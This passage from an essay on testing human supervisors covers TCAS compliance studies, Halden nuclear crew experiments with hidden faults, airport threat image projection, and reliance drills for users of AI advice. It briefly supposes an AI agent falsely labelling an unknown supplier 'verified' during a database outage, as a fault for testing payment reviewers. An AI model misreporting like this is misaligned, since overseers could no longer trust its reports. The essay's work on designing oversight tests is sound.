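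Another remedy is to let the autopilot carry out the advisory, a function that *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014) calls Auto-RA. An earlier study had found that pilots let it fly the manoeuvre in 83% of runs. When they disconnected it, the advisory was generally confusing and the controller had given a conflicting instruction, which is the situation the precedence rule is meant to resolve.

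Pritchett and Fleming report that automatic execution raised the share of runs with full compliance but greatly reduced the share of time in compliance during crossing climbs, in which an aircraft must climb through the other's altitude. IFALPA's *TCAS pilot training issues*, a bulletin from the international pilots' federation, notes that crossing advisories make up less than 2% of the total and can make pilots think TCAS is sending them towards the other aircraft. A problem in such a small group would barely change an overall average, much as the average hid the misleading predictions in the study of nurses.

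After the danger had passed, some pilots could not remember which autopilot modes they had been using, or which speed and altitude the controller had assigned, because the function's automatic manoeuvre had in effect erased those settings. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* nevertheless recommends Airbus' own version of the function to improve compliance. The evidence supports using it for ordinary advisories, but a pilot supervising the autopilot still has to decide whether to let it finish the manoeuvre.

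### What radar recordings show

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, a study for EUROCONTROL, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) collected a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Aircraft transmit a message when TCAS issues an advisory, so the researchers could compare each advisory with what the aircraft did next.

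The researchers started with 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and could assess 1,032 of them. Their main method, Method A, checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed at a fixed moment. By this measure, eight seconds after the advisory, 391 responses (38%) complied with it, 247 (24%) were too weak, 348 (34%) were opposite and 46 (5%) were excessive. The researchers repeated the check at 12 and 16 seconds for advisories that lasted that long.

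| Type of advisory | Followed at 8 seconds | Followed at 12 seconds | Followed at 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 33 of 148 (22%) | 19 of 91 (21%) | 6 of 42 (14%) |
| Descend | 31 of 122 (25%) | 27 of 88 (31%) | 9 of 39 (23%) |
| Level off | 324 of 759 (43%) | 435 of 695 (63%) | 397 of 624 (64%) |
| All, including a few orders to maintain vertical speed | 391 of 1,032 (38%) | 482 of 875 (55%) | 413 of 706 (58%) |

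The overall improvement comes almost entirely from orders to level off. Pilots given a climb order did no better with more time, though this may be partly due to selection. A well-flown climb can end the danger quickly, which would leave a larger share of badly flown climbs in the later columns.

A pilot can do everything that ICAO expects and still miss the eight-second deadline. A pilot in level flight who receives an order to descend at 1,500 feet per minute may take five seconds to react and then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach that speed at 0.25 g, missing the deadline by 0.1 seconds. If an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS issues an order to level off, the same response leaves it still descending at about 550 feet per minute after eight seconds.

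Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method, Method B, which accounts for the aircraft's initial vertical speed, the reaction time and the expected acceleration. According to *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study, Method B classified 55% of responses as followed at eight seconds, compared with 38% under Method A. At 12 seconds, the figures were 54% under Method B and 55% under Method A.

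The results of Methods A and B differed far more for opposite responses, with only 1% at eight seconds under Method B, compared with 34% under Method A. An earlier article, *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), had described opposite responses to level-off orders as cases in which pilots increased their vertical speed instead of reducing it. The Method B results suggest that most of these pilots were still correcting their course. An organisation that read only the Method A figure might conclude that a third of pilots defy TCAS, when the true share could be close to one in a hundred.

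Radar also introduces errors. It may record an advisory up to three seconds late, so some pilots had 11 seconds rather than eight, and the software that smooths radar tracks can misjudge vertical speed. Recordings from the aircraft would be more accurate, but airlines seldom share them. According to the study's summary, such data may be needed to decide which method is better. IATA has already chosen Method B for its own monitoring and planned to add it in 2025 to a dashboard where airlines can follow their results.

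### Comparing the simulator with real flights

The 68% in the simulator and the 38% in the air were measured too differently to show that pilots behave much better when researchers are watching. Suppose a climb advisory lasts 25 seconds, and the pilot reaches the required speed after nine seconds and then holds it. Method A counts this as not followed at eight seconds and as followed at 12. If a tester allows eight seconds for reaction and acceleration, the pilot complied for 16 of the remaining 17 seconds, or 94% of the time, but did not comply fully.

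Cleveland cites six months of US observations in which only 50–60% of aircraft exceeded 400 feet per minute when TCAS had ordered a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* describes a survey, carried out with IATA, in which 3,800 pilots from 95 countries reported not following 15% of advisories.

| Evidence | What counts as compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|
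| Pritchett and Fleming, simulator | Compliance for the whole advisory | 68% of runs |
| Pritchett and Fleming, simulator | Average share of the advisory's duration | 96.6% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, Method A | Required vertical speed at a fixed moment | 38% at 8 seconds, 55% at 12 |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, Method B | The same, allowing for reaction and acceleration | 55% at 8 seconds, 54% at 12 |
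| US observations that Cleveland cites | More than 400 feet per minute when TCAS ordered 1,500 | 50–60% |
| EUROCONTROL and IATA survey | Pilots' own reports | 85% |

US compliance is low even by a generous standard, so the poor results in Europe can't be due only to a strict deadline. The survey figure is higher, probably in part because a pilot who climbs too slowly will remember following the advisory.

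The encounters also differed. About two thirds of the European advisories were orders to level off. Drozdowski and Michalski explain that TCAS often issues these when an aircraft climbs or descends quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is 1,000 feet beyond it. The controller has separated the two correctly, but TCAS reacts to the speed of the climb or descent. The pilot only has to level off a little early, which is a much milder disagreement with the controller than the one at Überlingen. Radar recordings also don't include the controller's instructions, so they can't show how often pilots faced opposite orders or which order they followed.

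The classification mixes which instruction pilots choose with how they carry it out. A pilot who climbs too fast has chosen TCAS over the controller, yet Method A classifies the response as excessive rather than followed. Counting these responses as following TCAS raises the share at 12 seconds from 55% to 66%. This is close to the simulator's 68%, but the similarity means little because the two figures measure different things.

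In both the simulator and the radar data, a substantial share of responses fell short of what TCAS requires. The pilots, equipment and measures differed, so the problem is unlikely to be a product of either method. The simulator researchers knew what the controller had said, so they could link departures from the advisory to conflicting instructions, which is not possible with radar alone. The radar data show how pilots respond when advisories are rare. At roughly one first advisory per 7,000 flight hours, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would wait almost nine years for one, whereas the trained pilots in the simulator met 12 encounters in quick succession.

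### What a precedence rule settles

After Überlingen, pilots given opposite orders no longer have to work out which one usually takes priority. Each crew can expect the other to follow TCAS, and a tester already has a standard for scoring their responses. Michalski and Drozdowski's radar study also suggests that following the rule improves safety. It found that aircraft passed with more vertical distance between them when pilots followed the advisory correctly, and with less when they did not.

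But a ranking does not make the pilot react faster or climb at the right speed. In the terms of the payment example, it helps with choosing a rule, but not with noticing, acting or acting in time. Much of the shortfall in the European data seems to come from those other steps.

The rule doesn't ensure that pilots believe an advisory. In her doctoral research on alerting systems, Pritchett attributed pilots' departures from a system's commands partly to a lack of confidence in the system and partly to a mismatch between the commands and what pilots had decided from their own information. In *Characterizing Pilots' Interactions*, Coso, Fleming and Pritchett (2011) examined pilots' reports of TCAS incidents from 2008 to 2010 and similarly found that the traffic information available to pilots affected whether they agreed with and followed TCAS and the controller.

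According to Cleveland, such a mismatch arises because the cockpit display emphasises which aircraft are nearby, while TCAS calculates how soon they will meet. TCAS's thresholds also change with altitude, which the display does not show. A pilot may therefore receive an urgent order about an aircraft that is still distant. One pilot complained in an incident report about "descending into an airplane that is clearly descending". A better display might help, since people in Pritchett's doctoral research reacted more consistently when they could see the criteria behind an alert. But in the later simulator experiments, changes to the traffic display had no significant effect on compliance.

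Pilots also sometimes do not follow advisories for reasons that a display cannot remove. In the EUROCONTROL survey, the main reason, at 45%, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft. EUROCONTROL's *Network Manager Operational Safety Study* (2017) lists controllers' instructions and doubts about an advisory's credibility among the factors. The US circular mentions worry about departing from a clearance and fear of later scrutiny by the regulator. Managers could fix this by making clear that they will back a pilot who obeys TCAS.

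Seeing the other aircraft is a reasonable ground for disregarding an advisory, since TCAS works with imprecise altitudes and can't take account of what the pilot sees. But it can't explain every case. Michalski and Drozdowski found that pilots often failed to follow advisories at high altitude, contrary to a common belief that this happens mainly at low altitude, where aircraft close more slowly and pilots are more likely to see each other. A pilot may also be watching the wrong aircraft, or may not know that the other crew has received an advisory. Both aircraft received advisories in 172 of the 1,084 European encounters. In those cases, a pilot who relies on sight instead of the advisory also defeats a manoeuvre that the other crew has already begun.

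The safety exception makes such departures difficult to score. Pritchett and Fleming asked pilots to use their best judgment, so a pilot who disregarded an advisory may not have been breaking the experiment's instructions. Cleveland points out that compliance is not a goal in itself. A pilot who obeyed every advisory would score 100% for compliance even if one of them led towards a mountain, just as the reviewer who stops every payment has a perfect hit rate. To find out whether pilots understand the exception as well as the rule, testers would need to include a few encounters in which following TCAS is unsafe and count refusals in those encounters as correct.

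## Nuclear control-room crews whose instruments hide the fault

A pilot given two conflicting orders can follow a precedence rule, but such a rule doesn't help supervisors whose procedure depends on a reading they no longer have. Nuclear control rooms are a good place to study this problem because crews respond to accidents by working through written steps that often depend on instrument readings. Testers can hide a reading and see which step the crew takes next.

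In late 2006, the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, tested 14 crews of licensed operators from one nuclear plant on two simulated accidents: a broken tube in a steam generator and a loss of water supply to the steam generators. Each accident had a base version and a complex version with missing or misleading instruments. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Lois, Dang and colleagues, 2009) describes how the crews dealt with the broken tube.

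Each three-person crew had a shift supervisor who kept an overview and made the final decisions, a reactor operator who read out the procedure, and an assistant who carried out most of the steps. Those who answered a questionnaire had worked at the plant for 21 years on average. The crews practised handling tube ruptures in a simulator about twice a year.

### A procedure that looks for radiation

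In this type of reactor, hot radioactive water flows through thin tubes inside three steam generators. It boils the clean water around the tubes, and the steam drives a turbine. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the clean water. The crew must find the damaged generator and seal it off before it releases much radiation or fills with water.

The crew starts with a general diagnosis procedure. Step 19 is to check for radiation in samples from the generators, in the air drawn from the condenser, and in the steam lines. If they find any, they switch to a separate procedure for tube ruptures. In the base version, the radiation alarms sounded almost at once, and all 14 crews switched at step 19.

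The complex version began with a large break in a steam line at almost the same time as the tube rupture. The reactor shut down automatically and valves closed off the steam lines, as they should. Radiation could no longer reach the detectors on those lines, and the researchers disabled the remaining radiation readings on the steam side. Most crews therefore found no radiation at step 19, and the procedure directed them to the next step. Two crews did get a radiation reading there, one of them only when it returned to the step.

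The crews still had other evidence. The water level in the damaged generator kept rising, even after they had stopped feeding it. But two steps later in the procedure, they had to check whether the reactor pressure was stable or rising. If it was, they were to switch to a procedure for stopping emergency water injection. The pressure had often only just begun to fall when crews checked it, and several read it as stable.

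The injection procedure has a fold-out page that sends the crew to the tube-rupture procedure if a generator's water level rises. The diagnosis procedure also includes a water-level check, but it comes after the radiation check. The guidance therefore covered this accident, but in places that a crew could reach late or overlook.

Most crews, perhaps all, did not consider that closing the steam lines would keep radiation from reaching the detectors on them. Some treated the missing reading as evidence against a rupture, though it was very little evidence either way. The reviewer of the $300 payment could similarly treat an empty fraud-warning field as evidence against fraud when the supplier database is down.

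### How long the crews took

The researchers decided in advance that a crew succeeded if it entered the tube-rupture procedure, closed the damaged generator's steam outlets and stopped feeding it water within 20 minutes in the base version or 25 minutes in the complex one. These limits reflect how fast trainers expect crews to work, so a crew that missed one was slower than expected but had not damaged the reactor.

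The table gives each crew's time in minutes and seconds from the start of the leak. Rounded times are estimates based on the recorded start and end of the procedures.

| Crew | Base version | Complex version | How the crew reached the tube-rupture procedure in the complex version |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 13:06 | 19:59 | Own knowledge, confirmed by the fold-out page |
| B | 13:19 | 21:10 | Water level, at a later step of the diagnosis procedure |
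| I | 13:37 | 21:36 | Own knowledge, after the injection procedure and a restart |
| M | about 10 | about 22 | Fold-out page |
| G | 18:38 | 23:39 | Own knowledge |
| N | 21:29 | 24:37 | Own knowledge |
| H | 11:59 | 24:43 | Own knowledge, after two other procedures |
| K | 15:09 | 26:39 | Radiation reading at step 19 |
| D | 16:34 | 27:14 | Own knowledge, at a later step |
| A | 13:33 | 28:01 | Fold-out page |
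| C | 18:53 | about 29 | Own knowledge, after a long discussion |
| F | 18:45 | about 30 | Own knowledge, after the injection procedure and a restart |
| J | 17:38 | 32:08 | Own knowledge, after a restart and the steam-line procedure |
| E | 14:22 | 45:27 | Radiation reading, after the injection procedure and a return to step 19 |

One crew missed the limit in the base version, and seven missed it in the complex version. All 14 crews eventually identified the rupture and sealed off the generator, but every crew took 3 to 31 minutes longer in the complex version.

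Nearly all of the delay came before the crews entered the right procedure. They took about seven minutes on average to get from the start of the diagnosis procedure to the right one in the base version, and almost 21 in the complex version. Sealing off the generator then took about five minutes in the base version and six in the complex one. The crews knew how to deal with a tube rupture, but had trouble deciding that they had one, or that they could act on it without the radiation reading.

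The number of failures depends heavily on the time limit. If the base version's 20-minute limit had applied to the complex version, 13 crews would have failed, and with a 30-minute limit only three would have. Performance in the base version was also a poor guide to performance in the complex one. Crew N was the only crew to miss the limit in the base version, but it met the limit in the complex one. Crew E was in the middle of the group in the base version and by far the slowest in the complex one.

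### Knowledge, discussion and the written step

By Lois and colleagues' count, a written instruction guided or confirmed five crews' decision to switch. The other nine switched without one, mostly because they knew what the rising water level meant. Of the eight crews listed as relying on that knowledge alone, four met the time limit and four did not. Both crews that switched because of a radiation reading missed it, though crew K had also lost time dealing with the steam-line break.

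How crews discussed the evidence seems to explain some of the difference. In crew L, the fastest, the assistant pointed out the rising level while the reactor operator wanted to move to the injection procedure. The assistant suggested a tube rupture, and the reactor operator agreed. They made sure that no feedwater was entering the generator and ordered a sample. The supervisor ordered the switch less than four minutes after the assistant first mentioned the rising level.

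Crew C had much the same evidence. The reactor operator suggested the tube-rupture procedure, but the supervisor preferred the injection procedure, and neither could explain why the generator level was rising with no sign of radiation. The crew took almost seven minutes to decide, in loosely structured meetings. Even after entering the right procedure they worked slowly, and the level in the damaged generator rose from 72% to 99% before they sealed it off.

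Crew J decided early that a pipe had broken on the steam side and attributed the rising level to a break in the feedwater supply. Lois and colleagues see evidence of confirmation bias in how the crew read its instruments. The supervisor also failed to follow up on the reactor operator's suggestions.

However, fast crews did not always perform well. Crew I finished in under 22 minutes, but it overlooked the instruction on the fold-out page and did not at first realise that a steam line had broken. Its supervisor repeatedly took over other people's tasks. Lois and colleagues note that a supervisor who decides without consulting anyone can save time but gives colleagues fewer chances to catch mistakes. Crew N missed the limit in the base version partly because it held a meeting and checked everything thoroughly.

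Time was also an imperfect measure of the danger. Crew B met the time limit in the complex version, but the water level in its damaged generator had already reached the top of the gauge. Crew K missed the limit, but its level was only at 64%.

### A false valve signal and a threshold that never came

*International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011) describes a second hidden fault in the complex tube-rupture scenario. Later in the accident, crews had to open a relief valve to lower the pressure in the reactor and then close the valve, but it stuck slightly open. The signal showed the valve as open to half of the crews and as closed to the other half. Both groups had five minutes to give the order to shut off the leak with a second valve.

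Crews with the false signal could still have noticed that the pressure was not recovering as it should, or that the tank collecting water from the valve was getting hotter and fuller. No crew with the correct signal missed the limit. With the false signal, the task was one of the two hardest of the nine in the tube-rupture scenarios, according to *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, a later paper on the experiments. The other was identifying and isolating the rupture when the radiation readings were missing.

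The same paper describes an accident in which the steam generators lose their water supply. If the crew cannot restore the supply, it must cool the reactor directly by pumping in water and letting it out through relief valves. Under the procedure, the crew starts this cooling when the water level falls below 12% in two of the three generators. In the complex version, two of the three level indicators stuck slightly above 12% while the real level fell to zero, so a crew that followed the procedure literally would never start the cooling. A weakened pump also seemed to offer another way to restore the supply, but it could not work before the generators ran dry.

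The researchers set two deadlines for starting the cooling, one when the generators ran dry and another 25 minutes later. Meeting the first deadline was the hardest task in this accident when the indicators were stuck. But all ten crews in the analysis met the second deadline in each version, and those that missed the first in the complex version started the cooling soon afterwards.

Some operators in the Halden experiments and a later US study followed the exact wording of a procedure even when they understood its goal. They waited for the plant's state to get worse so that it would meet the condition in the procedure. The paper suggests that operators may do this to reduce mental effort in a stressful situation. Others skipped or misread steps, but crews could usually correct these slips quickly. Misjudging the situation tended to have more serious consequences.

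### Predicting the crews' errors

The experiment had a second purpose. To assess the risk of a nuclear accident, engineers estimate how likely operators are to fail at each task. They use human reliability analysis, a family of methods that consider factors such as the time available, the crew's training and the quality of the procedures. The methods often disagree, and researchers had seldom compared their predictions with what crews actually do.

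Thirteen teams from industry, regulators and research institutes made 14 sets of predictions for the tube-rupture scenarios. They received descriptions of the accidents, the crews and the procedures, and could ask questions but could not watch the crews. The Halden staff analysed the crews' performance without knowing the predictions, and a separate group summarised the predictions before it saw any results.

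With every method, the teams identified some of the factors that made the tasks easier or harder. They were less good at estimating the probability of failure. For a typical tube-rupture task, their estimates differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100, even excluding the highest and lowest. One team might expect one crew in ten to fail where another expected one in several hundred. No method was consistently too optimistic or pessimistic.

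The teams generally recognised which tasks were hardest but underestimated how hard they were. For the two hardest tube-rupture tasks, many estimates were below the range that the crews' results support. Teams also tended to miss that crews had trouble controlling the reactor's pressure as they lowered it, a task the procedures cover and the crews had practised.

Predictions for the loss of water supply differed less, by a factor of about ten. But the teams made them after discussing the tube-rupture results, so they knew more about the crews. Many teams assumed that a crew that missed the first deadline would be more likely to miss the second. The results suggest the opposite, perhaps because a crew waiting for the level to reach 12% was already prepared to act.

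Nearly every method in this comparison had only one team using it, so a bad prediction could have come from either the method or the team. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, supported a second study to address the first study's limits. Nine teams predicted the performance of four American crews, with two or three teams using each method.

The American crews also faced misleading instruments. In one scenario, a pump appeared to be delivering full flow to the steam generators, but an open valve diverted the water, and nothing in the control room showed the valve's position. In another, a failed electrical panel set off many alarms and kept the crew busy while the main pumps lost their cooling. The crew had to stop those pumps within a minute of recognising the problem. This was the hardest of the four tasks the researchers ranked.

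The US study confirmed that predictions roughly follow the order of difficulty but underestimate how hard the hardest tasks are. Analysts sometimes disagreed even when they used the same method, though some methods gave more consistent results than others. One estimate was unusually low because the team had misunderstood the task. The teams disagreed most about the easiest task, an ordinary tube rupture, where the highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of about 1,000. With so few teams and only four crews, the study can't establish which method is best.

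### Testing AI supervisors in the same way

The matched versions are the most useful feature of the Halden design. If the crews had faced only the complex accident, the researchers could not have told whether missing readings or poor training slowed them down. The crews' results in the base version make poor training for ordinary tube ruptures an unlikely explanation. The researchers also varied the order of the scenarios and avoided giving a crew two versions of the same accident in succession on the same day, to limit the effect of practice on the comparison.

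The complex tube-rupture version also included a broken steam line, which changed how the whole plant behaved, so the delay can't be attributed to the missing radiation readings alone. The comparison of the two valve signals better isolates the effect of the signal, because both groups had the same stuck valve and only the signal differed. Someone testing payment reviewers could likewise give two groups the same $300 request and disable the supplier database for only one.

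A time limit fixed in advance should be based on the task. For payments, it might be the moment the money leaves the account. Recording the time of each step also matters, because a count of seven failures alone would not have shown where the Halden crews lost time.

Testing whole crews revealed problems that a test of individuals would miss. In several crews, an operator suggested that a tube had ruptured before the supervisor was ready to act on it. Similarly, a company that tests its payment reviewer alone would not learn whether the finance manager listens when the reviewer reports a suspicion, or whether the two finish discussing it before the payment goes out.

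The researchers recorded enough to reconstruct the crews' reasoning. They filmed the control room, fitted two operators in each crew with head cameras, recorded conversations and logged every action. An observer sat in the room, and a process expert commented on each run. Afterwards, each crew went through the scenario phase by phase in an interview.

Analyzing runs in depth is expensive. For the task of finding and isolating the rupture, the researchers examined only nine of the 28 runs this way, choosing the fastest and slowest crews. Comparing extremes makes differences easier to see but can exaggerate their importance, since the crews in between may have shown the same habits. A company with a small budget for testing human supervisors of AI could record everyone's screen and voice, then study a random sample of cases as well as the extremes.

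The test also has to resemble the work. Crews at the home plant used panels and alarm tiles, while the Halden simulator used computer screens, so each crew had about eight hours of preparation. Even so, differences between the simulator and the plant caused some of the crews' problems sealing off the generator. Payment reviewers who first see an interface during a test could make errors unrelated to the AI.

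The faults must be plausible. Dang, Bye and colleagues explain in *An Empirical Study of HRA Methods* that it is easy to invent an accident so difficult that many crews fail, but hard to find one that does not depend on an extremely unlikely combination of events. An AI agent labeling an unknown supplier "verified" during a database failure is probably a plausible fault. If the phones, the payment log and the finance manager's email all failed at the same time, the test would reveal little about ordinary oversight.

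Companies could also copy the blind predictions by having the people who designed the oversight write down, before a test, how many reviewers they expect to miss each fault and why. The reliability analysts underestimated how hard the hardest tasks were, even though they were specialists with detailed information about the crews. If a company relies on its designers' estimates instead of a test, those estimates will probably be too optimistic about the cases that worry it most.

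## Injecting known errors into real work

The Halden crews knew that they were in a simulator and that something would probably go wrong. Supervisors at work mostly expect an ordinary day. To see how they respond then, testers can add a known error to their real work, provided they can remove it before it does harm. Airports have done this since the late 1990s, and researchers have proposed similar tests for people who rely on AI.

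### Fictional weapons in real bags

Airport security screeners look for weapons in X-ray images of passengers' bags. Threat image projection software adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the screen shows at once whether the item was a test. If it was, the screener checks the X-ray image again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. The software records whether the screener caught each test item.

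The idea is older than airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, cites a 1964 remark about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. The US aviation regulator began using the software at airports in late 1999. The regulator wanted to keep screeners alert, train them and measure their performance, according to *Airport Passenger Screening* (2003), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The regulator shut the software down right after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because it feared that screeners would mistake test images for real weapons and cause delays and panic. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which had taken over airport screening, began to restart the software in October 2003. By then the library had grown from about 200 images to 2,400, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2005).

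*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of results from one European airport. The data covered almost 1.2 million test images and 728 screeners, who knew the software was monitoring them. About 2.9% of bags carried a test image. The average hit rate was below 90% for the first two and a half years and rose over the period.

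Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false-stop rate. The software counted the ordinary bags that screeners rejected, but screeners were right to reject many of them because they contained another forbidden item, such as a large bottle of liquid. A high hit rate may therefore reflect caution as well as skill. Some systems for checked baggage solve this by showing complete, prepared images of bags with and without weapons. This doesn't work at a checkpoint, where the screener can see that the bag on the belt doesn't match the image.

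### How many tests it takes to judge one person

Test images vary in difficulty, so a screener can get a low score by bad luck. Buser and colleagues measured how much luck matters by splitting each screener's results into halves and checking how well the halves agreed. This gives the reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. A reliability of 0.7 means that 30% of the variation is due to chance.

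Reliability rises with the number of images. If it is r for a given number, then for k times as many it is:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the first six months, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. Doubling the number to 186 would raise it to 1.4 / 1.7, or about 0.82. For a single image, k in the formula is 1/93 and the reliability is about 0.02, so one miss is very weak evidence of how good a screener is.

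| Reliability | What it is good enough for | Images needed, first six months | Images needed, last six months | Screeners who saw too few in the last six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Comparing groups, or a first indication | 93 | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | Minimum for decisions about one person | 159 | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | Preferable for decisions about one person | 357 | 728 | 100% |

The numbers roughly doubled because screeners' scores moved closer together as the average approached its ceiling, which made it harder to tell good screeners from very good ones. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate nears 90%.

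Authorities have judged individual screeners on less evidence than this. Under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. In the United States, GAO reported in 2005 that TSA did not plan to judge individuals by these results because it did not think the results alone adequately reflected a screener's performance. But the security directors of over 60% of the airports in GAO's survey used them in individual evaluations or planned to. By 2009, TSA's web page *Threat Image Projection* listed evaluating individual performance as one of the software's uses.

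An airport can also pool the same data from many screeners to study working conditions. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which the hit rate fell by 2% after ten minutes when the workload was high, then declined faster as the shift went on.

### Tests that look like tests

A high score is only reassuring if the fictional weapons are as hard to find as real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 test images and judged 34% of them unrealistic in some way. In some images, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay at an odd angle to neatly packed belongings. Others showed a scene no attacker would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray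 but only 8% of those with a bag.

The screeners had just spent an hour learning to recognise such flaws, so they may have found more than they would have noticed at work. Before answering questions about specific flaws, they judged whether each image looked artificial in general, and said yes for only 14%. Even so, a screener who learns to look for odd angles can score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

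Another problem is that the rising hit rate may reflect memory as well as skill. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had two libraries, each with about 1,000 images showing about 250 objects from four angles. A screener who saw the average of 345 test images every six months would have seen each object about five times in four years, or somewhat less often because the airport replaced some images.

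Buser and colleagues checked the scores against almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these items, a lower rate than for the test images. But screeners who caught more of the test images also did better on the covert tests. A hit rate one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50% higher odds of catching a real item, which would mean catching about 85% of them instead of 79%. The test images are therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real weapons get through.

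It is less certain that the test images make screeners better at finding real weapons. Airports hope so, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier laboratory attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was a burst of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms, so participants may simply have become more suspicious. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also reports a benefit, from four more recent experiments that spread the test items out as airports do. Neither result shows what happens over years of daily work.

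Frequent tests can also lead people to the wrong conclusion. If every weapon a screener sees is a test image, a message that there is no test image may seem to mean that the bag is safe, when it should mean that the bag may contain a real weapon. Buser and colleagues give this as one reason to keep running covert tests with real objects. A payment reviewer could make the same mistake by holding a suspicious request, learning that it was not a test, and releasing it.

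### Drills for people who use AI advice

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar test for people who receive advice from an AI. It defines a person as over-reliant if that person tries to follow the AI's advice on a problem they would solve more effectively alone. In a reliance drill, testers deliberately make the advice worse and see whether the person still tries to follow it. The paper compares this to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff.

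The main example is a doctor who answers patients' emails using replies drafted by an AI. The doctor can edit a draft or send it unchanged, and may be tempted not to read it closely when busy.

The testers first choose which error to add. It must not be too obvious, but it must matter enough that accepting it would reveal over-reliance. Accuracy matters more than speed in medical emails, so the testers add a small error that could harm the patient's health.

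An unannounced drill during normal work is the most realistic option, but a drill in a separate training environment is the safest. Hunter and colleagues consider the risk of drills during normal work low in this case, because most emails are not urgent and the hospital can block the system from sending anything during a drill. Doctors could also suspend drills when a patient needs an immediate answer.

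During the drill, the AI puts a mistake into perhaps one email in a thousand, and the hospital flags any doctor who tries to send it. Afterwards, the testers check for harm, including harm to the doctors. Some may become anxious about being tricked, or stop trusting the AI even when it is right. Others may switch to an AI that the hospital does not monitor. Finally, the hospital corrects over-reliance, starting with a simple warning and moving on to training if the problem continues. If many doctors fail, the hospital may need to change how they work with the AI, or stop using it.

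Hunter and colleagues' example has two standards for failure, and a hospital would need to settle which applies before scoring it. They first flag doctors who try to send the faulty email, but elsewhere they warn doctors who fail to report the error. A doctor who quietly corrects the draft and sends it would pass by one standard and fail by the other. The correction protects this patient, but the hospital only learns that its AI makes such mistakes if somebody reports them.

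The drills would also be too rare to judge individual doctors. A doctor who sends 40 AI-drafted emails a day, 220 days a year, would get about nine drills a year. If doctors differ from one another about as much as the screeners did, even a rough comparison would need 93 results per doctor, which would take more than ten years to collect. But 100 such doctors would together get about 880 drills a year. If they caught 80% of the errors, the hospital would know that rate to within about three percentage points.

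Hunter and colleagues suggest a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer multiple-choice questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills. They report no results, but comparing the last two groups would show whether drills reduce over-reliance and whether they make students reject good advice. The trial would be a useful start, although a one-hour test can't show whether the effect of a drill lasts.

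### Where the definition is hard to apply

Suppose a draft email tells a patient that she can take a new painkiller with her blood pressure tablets. A safety notice issued last week warns against the combination, but the doctor has not seen it and would have given the same advice unaided. The doctor is not over-reliant by Hunter and colleagues' definition, having done no worse than they would have alone, but a drill that flags everyone who sends the email would still flag them.

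The definition seems right about the doctor. A warning to be more vigilant would not help someone who lacks the information. Still, the patient would have received dangerous advice, so the hospital should record a miss and find a better way to circulate safety notices.

To tell the two problems apart, testers need to know what doctors would write without the draft. If eight in ten unaided doctors give the right advice, but only three in ten correct the mistake when they see it in a draft, the draft is causing errors. If only one in ten gets it right unaided, the drill mostly measures doctors' knowledge. Hunter and colleagues tell testers to choose errors that make the AI worse than the person's own baseline, but in the email example they assume that doctors' baseline is high rather than measuring it.

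An error is easier to deal with when finding it takes more time than it is worth. Suppose one draft in a thousand contains a particular error, checking a draft for it takes two minutes, and the check finds it 80% of the time. The hospital's doctors would spend about 42 hours checking for each error they catch. That may be reasonable for a dangerous dose, but not for a wrong extension number.

Hunter and colleagues let organisations count speed as part of effectiveness. By that standard, a doctor who lets the wrong extension number through is not over-reliant, because checking every number would be less effective. Testers have to decide how serious an error must be before it outweighs the time saved, which Hunter and colleagues admit is subjective. Where nobody can set the threshold in advance, they suggest injecting errors of varying severity and asking whether the organisation can accept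 the ones that go unnoticed. A hospital should answer that question before it learns which doctors missed which errors, or it may excuse respected doctors and blame others for the same mistake.

A deeper problem with comparing the AI's advice to what a person would do alone is that a supervisor can also read the AI's draft and correct it. Suppose the AI makes one serious error in 1,000 emails and a doctor working unaided makes 20. A doctor who sends every draft unread will send far fewer bad emails than one who ignores the AI, but the definition still calls the first doctor over-reliant on the one faulty draft. If reading catches four errors in five, a doctor who checks every draft will send one bad email in 5,000. Careful checking is therefore a better standard of comparison for supervisors than working alone.

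### Faulty requests in an agent's approval queue

Permission requests from AI agents are a natural place for testers to inject faults. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites an international scientific report's finding that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent fails. This makes each approval prompt more important. A company could test its reviewers with several kinds of faulty request.

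| Injected request | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
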